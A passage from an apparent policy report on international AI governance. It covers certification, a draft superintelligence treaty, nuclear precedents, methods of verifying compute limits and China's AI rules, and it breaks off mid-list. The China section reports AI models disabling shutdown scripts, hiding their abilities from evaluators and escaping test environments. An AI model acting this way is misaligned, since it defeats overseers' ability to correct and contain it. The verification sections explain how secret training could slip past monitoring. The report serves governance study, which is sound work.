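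The system for fighting money laundering is similar, but its punishment is less official. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has about 40 members, sets rules for the world's banks. It evaluates whether countries have the right laws and whether those laws work, and puts weak performers on a public "grey list". Banks and investors become warier of grey-listed countries, even though FATF doesn't tell anyone to stop doing business with them. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Listed countries often have other troubles, though, and their effects are hard to separate from the effect of the list.

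Pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works slowly. In South Africa's case, evaluators published a critical report in October 2021. FATF put the country on its grey list in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after it had completed 22 agreed reforms. Four years is tolerable for banking law, but a country could train several generations of AI models in that time.

FATF's standards also require countries to make their banks appoint compliance managers and have an independent audit function test their controls. FATF has thus put watchdogs inside private companies in most of the world without employing any of them. An AI organisation could do the same by refusing to certify any state whose law doesn't require embedded evaluators, or whose evaluators depend on the company for their jobs.

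The weakness is that the global body audits only the regulator. ICAO audited the American system in 2007 and rated it highly, but the FAA later certified the Boeing 737 MAX. An audit of laws, staffing and procedures can show that a regulator is able to do its job, but not that it did so in a particular case.

### Would trade pressure work for AI?

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control at a border. An airliner has to land where officials can turn it away, but an AI model can arrive over the internet. Members could stop their companies from paying for an uncertified state's AI service, but they would struggle to stop people from downloading a free model. Tracing an uncertified model that had helped to design a car or write an accounting program would be harder still.

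Controlling chips is a better way to enforce rules, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposed an international agency that would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI. States that failed certification could not import advanced chips. Access to chips would be the main reward for joining.

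Trager and colleagues also cite a large 2022 treaty review by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that trade links make agreements effective. The review found that treaties on trade and finance usually achieved their aims, while most others did not. But a treaty about trade differs from a safety treaty enforced through trade penalties. The review's finding that enforcement provisions might help other kinds of treaties is more relevant, but also more tentative.

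I expect a country's size to be the main difficulty. Losing access to foreign chips or customers would be a disaster for a country like the one in the example. But the United States designs most of the leading chips and has most of the frontier developers, so it would be the one cutting other countries off, and nobody could easily do the same to it. China has lived with American chip controls for years and has built frontier models anyway. Certification could be a good way to bring the other 190 or so countries into line with rules that the United States and China had already accepted.

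### A treaty led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, started with those two countries. In November 2025, its researchers published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers believe that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to make such AI safe, so certifying a system would not show that it is safe.

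Members would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and let inspectors approve smaller ones. They would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better methods would otherwise make up for the limit on computing power. People could keep using existing models, and specialised work such as drug discovery could continue.

The treaty would have two main organs:

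- The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can add others. It sets policy and the budget, approves surprise inspections and appoints the Director-General. Every decision to act needs consensus.
- The Coalition Technical Body, under the Director-General, tracks chips, oversees the research limits and proposes changes to the technical rules. The Director-General serves four years, renewable once, and the Council can recall them early.

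The Director-General can change some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council can amend the treaty by consensus, while other members can only recommend amendments.

The draft includes a form of embedded evaluator. The United States and China could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers, to check that nobody there is doing banned research.

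The consensus rule creates a large hole, though. If Washington suspected a secret project in China, the Council could order an inspection only if China agreed, and the same goes for finding that China had broken the treaty. The drafters say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop them. (No state has ever asked for one, so a strong right on paper may not get much use either.)

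Scher and colleagues compensate by having each of the two powers run its own checks, with full access to the Technical Body's information. Each could also act alone under the draft, which allows "Protective Actions" against anyone close to building superintelligence, member or not. Sanctions should normally come first, but cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes could follow. The state that acts must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends, and other members promise not to retaliate. China would probably still see an American strike on one of its data centres as a provocation, whatever the treaty said, and the United States would probably see a Chinese strike the same way.

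A member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording is standard in arms control and leaves the judgement to the withdrawing state, but the conditions are unusually harsh. The state must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

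| | Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make frontier AI meet minimum standards | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe |
| Who supervises developers | National regulators | National agencies, with international inspectors |
| Who has most say | Open; perhaps a board with seats for leading AI states | The United States and China, each with a veto |
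| Penalty | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort |
| Military AI | Left out | Covered by the same limits |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist and that the United States would lose its lead under it. They propose building towards it in stages. For now, the treaty is useful mostly because it spells out what a real halt would require, down to the notice period.

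### The nuclear precedent

The United States proposed an even more powerful body in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the UN, an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mining onward, and license the rest. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would destroy its bombs.

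The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. That December, the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent, so it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much more modest. It promoted peaceful nuclear technology and checked that countries receiving help didn't divert it to weapons. Its role grew under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material in return for access to civilian technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, but didn't have to accept the same inspections.

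Iraq exposed a basic flaw in this system, whose routine inspections weren't designed to look for things a country left out of its declarations. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material it declared and checked its declarations competently. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at a site they had been visiting for years.

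The agency already had the right to ask for special inspections when its information was inadequate, but had rarely used it. After Iraq, it began to accept intelligence from governments. In 1993, it demanded a special inspection in North Korea, which refused. In 1997, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to undeclared places and the right to take environmental samples. States choose whether to adopt it, and about 140 have. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

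### What carries over to AI

Like the inspectors in Iraq, a global AI body that visited only the data centres and developers on an official list would miss a secret project, and might make everyone else feel safer than they were. It would need the right to inspect other sites, and tips from intelligence services and employees to know where to look.

The Baruch Plan shows the risk of asking a rival to accept controls first. The United States wanted international controls in place before it gave up its atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union suspected that it would never give them up. China would probably be just as suspicious of an American offer to slow AI development once inspectors were working in China.

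Other parts of the comparison are much weaker:

- Private companies develop most frontier AI. Governments owned or tightly controlled most early nuclear work, so a promise by the state covered the people doing it. An American president who promised inspections today would need laws to make the companies open their doors.
- Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing. A thief can copy a model and leave the original where it was, and nobody can recall the copies.
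- Power stations don't run on weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors have a physical difference to look for. The same AI model may help one customer fix software and another attack it, and huge numbers of people already use such models.

The biggest difference from the nuclear system is that an AI body would have to inspect the leading AI powers themselves. The nuclear powers built their system mainly to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, an interest they shared, as Trager and colleagues observe. No nuclear power has ever accepted the full IAEA inspections that the treaty imposes on everyone else. Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer precedent, but the two governments inspected each other and didn't give the job to a global agency.

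For reasons like these, many of the scholars covered in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) advise against copying any single institution.

### Votes, money and secrets

The IAEA's board has 35 members and can find a violation by majority vote. In February 2006, it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council's five permanent members can veto any action it might take in response, but they can't block the board's findings. An AI body could work the same way, with its inspectors or a majority of its board deciding whether a state had broken the rules and the great powers keeping their vetoes over punishment. Washington and Beijing would find this easier to accept than Baruch's plan, and it would be more informative than a council of two that can't criticise either member.

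Powerful states will still want more influence than one vote in 193. Trager and colleagues list the usual ways to provide it: votes weighted by something like GDP, permanent seats, or decisions by consensus, which in practice tends to favour the strong. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries that are currently most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would give seats to new leaders in the field without a dispute over changing the treaty.

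Whoever funds the body can threaten to withhold the money. The United States contributes about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. In 1982, it suspended its participation for several months and withheld money after other members rejected Israel's credentials. The draft treaty would make only Executive Council members pay, so two governments would provide the whole budget at first. Money from the developers would reduce that dependence but make the body depend on the companies it regulates, as an industry-funded American regulator would. Combining state contributions with a reserve that covers a year or two of inspections would be safer than either arrangement.

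Secrecy may be the hardest of the three to manage. Governments fear that inspectors will pass their methods to rival states, and they have some reason to. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Someone inspecting AI development might learn a training technique that can be described on one page and is worth billions of dollars.

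The IAEA had to protect secrets when it began to receive intelligence from governments. It limited access to a few staff, made them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the director general privately. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied these measures and argued that they led governments to share more. Trager and colleagues thought similar precautions would reduce the risk of leaks from an AI body but not remove it. They mainly propose to protect secrets by keeping international staff out of the leading developers, which means trusting the national regulator. A state could also recommend a safety standard without explaining the technical discovery behind it, but other states might then suspect that the standard was meant to slow them down.

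### A club or a universal body

A small group can agree faster and on stricter rules than a large one. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began in 1989 with 16 members, wrote its standards against money laundering within a year, and used the importance of its members' banks to get other countries to adopt them. China joined in 2007, and more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to the standards, though most had no say in writing them.

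The same approach could go wrong in AI. Ho and colleagues warned that a club of like-minded states may find it harder to enlist others later. According to LawAI's review, a body open to all states may adopt only the rules that its most reluctant members will accept, while one that excludes China may split the world into two systems. FATF could wait 18 years for China because China wasn't then a centre of world finance, but an AI club without China would leave out one of the two countries whose developers matter most.

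The draft treaty has the opposite membership problem, because it includes both leading powers but binds other members to rules they can't vote on. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join because of the two powers' influence, the benefits of membership and, where necessary, sanctions. India or France might accept these terms in an emergency, but would surely ask for a seat first.

One body doesn't need to hold every power. The Carnegie Endowment expected several overlapping institutions instead of one, which seems both more likely and better. Almost every country can take part in pooling science, where slow decisions do little harm. Limits on the largest training runs need the agreement of very few states at first, provided they include the United States and China. Certification could then extend the rules to other states, which should get a vote on the standards their regulators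 have to meet. With several institutions, though, countries may choose the most lenient one, or each institution may assume another is dealing with a danger.

### Too much power, or rules that never change

A body with enough power to stop dangerous AI could also do harm. One early proposal in LawAI's review called for an agency "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". Whoever controlled such an agency could favour their own country's developers, spy on researchers or keep useful technology from poorer states. In a milder example of misuse, some governments have cited FATF's rules on terrorist financing to justify restricting charities they dislike, which FATF has acknowledged as a problem.

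Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse because, without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is coming soon and would obey its owners. For someone who doubts either, the treaty would definitely concentrate power in order to prevent something speculative.

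This objection applies much less to the weaker designs. A body that certifies regulators has no chips, no troops and no authority over any researcher. Independent courts, published decisions and a right of appeal would help at every level, but the draft treaty provides little of any of them. The Executive Council, which makes the rules, would also decide the case of a state accused of a violation.

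Rules can also stay in force after they stop being useful. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) drew on the history of other treaties to warn that a central institution could be slow and brittle, and that locking in a bad design might be worse than having no central body. AI rules become outdated quickly. In 2025, California adopted a computing threshold 100 times the one Trager and colleagues had given as an example two years earlier.

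Treaties can be more flexible than this. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote of the members can tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member without a new treaty. The draft AI treaty also allows quick changes, but they last only 30 days unless the Council approves them. After that, either power can block a change, even one that would relax an obsolete limit.

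An expiry date would be a stronger safeguard. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. An AI treaty could run for five years, so its supporters would have to show it was still needed. But a fixed end date would give each side a reason to spend the final year preparing to race.

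## How could rival states check that each other complies?

A treaty on AI won't last long if each side suspects the other of breaking it in secret. Checking compliance, which diplomats call verification, has to satisfy a government that assumes the worst about its rival. Some of the methods for AI are decades old and ready to use, but those that would show what a computer has been doing still need years of work.

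### What is hard to see and what is hard to hide

Until 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union checked their nuclear weapons agreements from outside, using satellites and other intelligence. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that this approach wouldn't be enough for rules on AI development. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture looks much the same whatever the chips are computing. The chips that train a new model can also run an old one or forecast the weather, and models are easy to copy.

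It is also hard for a government to prove that it has no data centres other than those it has shown inspectors. The more it reveals to prove this, the more a rival can exploit. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him.

A large training run needs things that are hard to hide. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type in AI data centres, draw about 10 megawatts continuously and need heavy cooling equipment. Many people also have to know about the work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini credited 1,254, according to a count in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,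 2025). Those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the computing jobs that a country declared happen as described? Did those jobs follow the rules? Did the declared data centres run any other jobs? Does the country have data centres that it never declared? A country that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as good as its weakest check.

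### A training limit in chips and days

Scher and colleagues set the training limit in their draft treaty at 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 manages in practice. Dividing 10^24 by that rate gives 2.5 billion seconds of work for one chip, or about 29,000 chip-days. The more chips someone has, the sooner they reach the limit:

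| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About five years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | About three days |
| 100,000 | About seven hours |

The first row shows why the draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and their owner would need a very long time to exceed the main limit with them.

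The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a strict limit. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. Other proposals are looser. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found four that name a ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A secret site with 10,000 chips would need three days for a training run that breaks the lowest ceiling and almost eight years for one that breaks the highest. The highest ceiling is therefore much easier to check, but it allows a thousand times more computing for training.

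Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10^24 operations when the treaty is signed would need one twenty-seventh as many three years later, and the owner of 16 chips could train it in about 67 days. After a little over four years it would need fewer than 10^22 operations, so nobody would have to approve or monitor the run.

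Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2. Members could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. The draft bans research into better algorithms to prevent this.

A ban on research is even harder to check than a limit on training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want more chips.

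### The main methods

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Chips that go missing or move | Who owns how many chips, and where they are | Partly; sales records exist, and location checks are at an early stage |
| Satellites | Large undeclared data centres | The site and size of buildings | Yes |
| Visits to data centres | Missing, extra or altered equipment | Layout and inventory | Yes |
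| Records of computation | Banned or undeclared training | Models and training methods, unless encryption protects them | No; it needs years of development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff know, unless both sides limit the questions | Yes, given legal protection |
| Intelligence gathering | Hidden projects | The target's secrets, and the spies' sources if they share what they find | Yes |

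#### Counting and locating chips

New chips are relatively easy to track because few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow each chip from the production line to a monitored building, or halt production if tracking failed.

Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it identified held only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. In a month, a thousand chips could complete a training run that the draft treaty bans.

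The US government's need to enforce its export controls has produced some useful tools. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes one that measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The paper estimates that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a network of servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for a chipmaker. Nvidia is already developing a version. The method can't locate a chip sitting in a warehouse, though, and a skilled owner could distort the timing.

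Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and giving their owners a day or two to send them to a nearby American embassy. China would not accept that in a treaty, nor would it trust location servers run by Nvidia. The two governments would need a register and a server network that neither controlled alone and that also covered Chinese-made chips. They might also have to exempt some military sites or find a way to monitor chips without revealing their locations, since an army that depends on its chips won't want a rival to know where they are.

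#### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like that on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten took the 10-megawatt figure from one open study, whose software found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better, but these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

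Verification is the weakest part of the draft treaty. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could reach the treaty's limit in three days, and satellites might never find a site with 1,000. Governments would have to rely on sales records, spies and whistleblowers to find such sites.

Spying doesn't require the other side's consent, and even missing information can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Silence would be a weaker clue today because AI companies already publish much less than they used to. A government that learns of a violation may also be unable to prove it in public without revealing its source.

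#### Visiting declared data centres

An inspector who walks through a data centre sees the building, the equipment and the wiring, but very little that would help a competitor. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about visits for this reason, and because American and Soviet inspectors visited missile sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. They advise governments to start keeping AI chips away from military bases now, so that future inspectors can check the chips without seeing the bases.

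With millions of chips in the world, inspectors could check only samples, and they would have to make sure that machines work and that people are who they claim to be. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers in place of the real ones, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

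Cameras could monitor sites between inspections, as they do at nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has many such tools. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews each one for lessons about AI.

#### Checking what the chips computed

Counting chips in a data centre doesn't reveal whether they are training a banned model. The developer's records would, but they contain its most valuable secrets. Researchers hope to get around this with encryption. One version would work like this:

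1. While a job runs, equipment in the data centre makes a digital fingerprint of its code, its data and the finished model. The fingerprint gives nothing away, but anyone who later receives the originals can tell whether they match it.
2. The inspecting side chooses some jobs to check.
3. The developer sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre, which both countries helped to build and guard.
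4. Computers there compare the originals with the fingerprints, repeat part of the work, and test whether the job obeyed the rules.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Both countries have to trust whatever makes the fingerprints. Some AI chips already have security features that could make them, but China would be relying on American chips, and nobody can fully examine a finished chip without destroying it. A separate device in the data centre's network would be easier for both sides to inspect. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop such devices in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are less hopeful about the strongest versions, which would require companies to redesign proprietary hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world.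 These records would provide evidence about declared chips but would not help find undeclared ones.

Inspectors could also use power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre had done, subtract the computing used by its declared jobs, and ask for an explanation if a large amount were left over. This works better for large violations than for small ones. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 3 million chip-days of computing a month, and a run that breaks the draft treaty's limit needs only 29,000, or about 1 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that outside sensors are imprecise, so a run that small could easily fall within the margin of error.

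Harack and colleagues judged that countries couldn't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For detailed rules on AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even then. Baker and colleagues also thought people could probably get around the technical verification methods until engineers made substantial progress. If governments want these methods for a treaty in 2031, they should already be funding them.

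#### Asking the people who know

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Inspectors could regularly interview a developer's staff in private, asking each person the same short list of agreed questions. Limiting the questions in this way would protect trade secrets. Rewards for whistleblowers would also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that a treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

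Researchers disagree about how much to rely on whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence. Baker and colleagues count these as three separate layers of verification, alongside three technical ones. Scher expects whistleblowers and spies to be the best way to find secret projects. Harack and colleagues doubt that a treaty should depend on what staff disclose, because a government determined to cheat would choose loyal people and keep them away from inspectors. That seems right for a small military project, but a government would struggle to vet everyone involved in a very large one.

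AI may undermine this method. As it takes over more research, a secret project will need fewer people, which leaves fewer who could report it. Someone will still have to build the data centre and pay for the electricity, but they may not know what the data centre is for.

### How reliable does detection have to be?

No combination of these methods would catch every violation. A simple game shows why it might not have to. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. The numbers are invented, and each shows how much the first state likes the result:

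| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| The first state restrains | 3 | 0 |
| The first state races | 4 | 1 |

Without verification, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 3 each.

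Now suppose both states agree to hold back, and that if one catches the other cheating, both go back to racing. Let *p* be the chance that a state that cheats is caught. It gets 4 if it isn't caught and 1 if it is, so on average it gets 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3, so keeping it is better when 4 − 3*p* is less than 3, which means *p* is greater than one in three.

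That is an encouragingly low bar. Three methods that would each catch a cheat only 15 percent of the time would together catch it about 39 percent of the time, if they fail independently.

The result changes if governments are afraid of losing control of AI. A state that races alone might win, but it might also build something it can't control. If that risk lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, a state no longer gains by cheating on a partner who holds back, even if nobody would ever find out.

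But both states might still race, because a state that expects the other to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state now does better by holding back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will too. Verification would no longer be needed to deter cheating, but it would still be needed to reassure each state that the other is holding back. Convincing leaders that uncontrolled AI is dangerous could therefore help a treaty as much as better sensors would, as long as each side knows that the other is convinced.

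The model leaves out several things that would make an agreement harder:

- Detection may come too late. If a cheat has already gained so much that being caught still leaves it with 3, even certain detection won't make cheating worse than restraint.
- Inspectors make mistakes. If there were a 20 percent chance that a false alarm would restart the race, keeping the agreement would be worth only 2.6, and the chance of catching a cheat would have to exceed about 47 percent.
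- The state that catches a cheat may not respond. It might find the evidence ambiguous, or fear the cost of ending the treaty.
- There are more than two states, and companies and armies don't always do what their governments want.

Nobody knows the real payoffs either. A government that sees AI as the key to military dominance might value racing alone at 10, in which case the chance of detection would have to be more than 78 percent.

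### Could a company's watchdog convince a foreign government?

Most of these methods deal with chips and buildings. If a treaty also required developers to test their models properly, governments would need evidence from people inside the companies, such as embedded evaluators.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including resident auditors. As a precedent, he cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He also lists a cheaper option, in which at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign statements that it is doing no banned research. He thinks a highly competent cheat would easily get around this.

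A foreign government would have good reason to doubt a company's watchdog. Watchdogs exist to catch companies that mislead their boards, their regulators or the public, but a treaty also has to deal with a company and its government cheating together. If an American evaluator at OpenAI discovered a secret government project, she would be unlikely to tell Beijing, because she might go to prison for it. A Chinese evaluator would be at least as unlikely to tell Washington.

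Redactions would also cause distrust. When Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, American readers could believe it was protecting trade secrets, but a Chinese official would have to consider whether it was hiding a violation.

Some changes would make the reports more believable abroad:

- The foreign government picks some of the records behind a report, and the neutral data centre rechecks them. Fingerprints made at the time would show if anyone had altered the records later.
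- Evaluators may answer an agreed set of questions from treaty inspectors without asking the company or their own government. Both countries would probably have to change their secrecy laws to allow this.
- Neither the company nor its government can appoint or remove an evaluator alone.
- Evaluators in both countries have the same access and the same protection.

The first of these matters most because it doesn't require anyone to trust the evaluator. It resembles the repeat measurements that kept auditors honest in Gujarat, except that a rival state would choose which measurements to repeat.

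A stronger arrangement would put foreign inspectors inside AI companies, as the draft treaty would allow the United States and China to do. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites since 1991, when they set up a joint agency to end mutual suspicion about their nuclear programmes. The IAEA also draws its own conclusions. But relations between the two countries had already improved a great deal, and neither had a bomb. An AI company would have much more to lose from a foreign inspector who could read its code.

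Domestic evaluators could monitor a company day to day, while foreign inspectors visit occasionally to recheck a sample. This would also help when a company breaks the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a government promptly reports a violation on its own territory, others have a reason to believe it wasn't involved. It can do so only if someone inside the company tells it quickly, and a large data centre could finish a run banned under the draft treaty's limit in seven hours.

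Watchdogs at known developers can't inspect a secret laboratory. They might notice if a group of senior researchers left for jobs that nobody would describe, but a government could recruit people from universities or the army instead. Rival states would still need chip records and spies to detect secret laboratories, however good the watchdogs were.

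## What does China require at home and want abroad?

Chinese companies, unlike their American rivals, must assess a chatbot's security and get the government to accept the result before they offer the chatbot to the public. But the assessment mostly covers the chatbot's answers, and the binding rules contain little about models that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Abroad, Beijing wants the United Nations to lead on AI, and has also founded its own organisation.

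### A rulebook built product by product

China has no general AI law, although experts have drafted some, as the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI noted in October in *AI Safety in China* (2026). Instead, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has written rules with other ministries as each type of product has spread.

China regulated recommendation algorithms first. Since March 2022, a company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people has had to assess the algorithm's security and file a description of it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The same rules let users turn off personalised recommendations and require delivery platforms to respect their drivers' rights to pay and rest. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023.

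After ChatGPT appeared, the CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Output must uphold "core socialist values" and not incite people to overthrow the state. Providers must also respect copyright and personal data. Any service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing, in practice before launch. But the measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a model that a company builds and uses internally is exempt.

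The CAC and other agencies later made labelling compulsory. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have needed a label that people can notice and another in the file's metadata, and platforms must check for both.

The legislature also amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. In a new clause on AI, the state promises to support research and computing and to improve ethics rules and risk monitoring. Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #23*, interpreted the clause as a sign of official attention but found no new legal requirements in it.

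| Instrument | In effect | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rules | March 2022 | Yes | Public opinion, users and platform workers |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes | Illegal content and training data |
| Ethics review measures | December 2023 | Yes | Sensitive research |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Yes | Telling AI content from human work |
| Safety standard for generative AI | November 2025 | Formally optional, but the CAC relies on it | The chatbot's answers and training data |
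| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Yes, but the AI clause adds no duties | Support for AI and general oversight |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No | Many risks, including loss of control |

### The framework and loss of control

Chinese officials write most openly about catastrophic risk in non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance.

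China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) pointed out that even the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024, considered the possibility that AI would become autonomous and try to seize control from humans. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that version 2.0, released a year later, kept the Communist Party's usual focus on "information content risks" and also responded to recent advances in AI. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the second version a "major leap". According to China Daily's summary of his view, the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

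China's TC260 committee published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. Much of it resembles what a Western safety team might write. The framework warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that humans may be unable to predict or control how fast and in what direction it develops. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of test environments into other people's systems. It also proposes work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks.

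But the framework also calls innovation and development the first priority, and it is not mandatory, so a company could ignore the sections on loss of control without breaking any law. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework as a benchmark that regulators may follow. That gives it some influence, since a company that hopes for a quick filing has a reason to please the CAC.

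Other official bodies vary in how seriously they take the danger. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's potential use in biology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a large state-affiliated think tank had earlier accepted that loss of control was a real risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking.

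### One model from testing to release

Suppose the tester whose model escaped its test environment in three runs out of forty works in Hangzhou instead of California. The model would reach the public like this:

1. While the company is training and testing the model, it doesn't need the CAC's permission. If the research is ethically sensitive, an ethics committee has to approve it.
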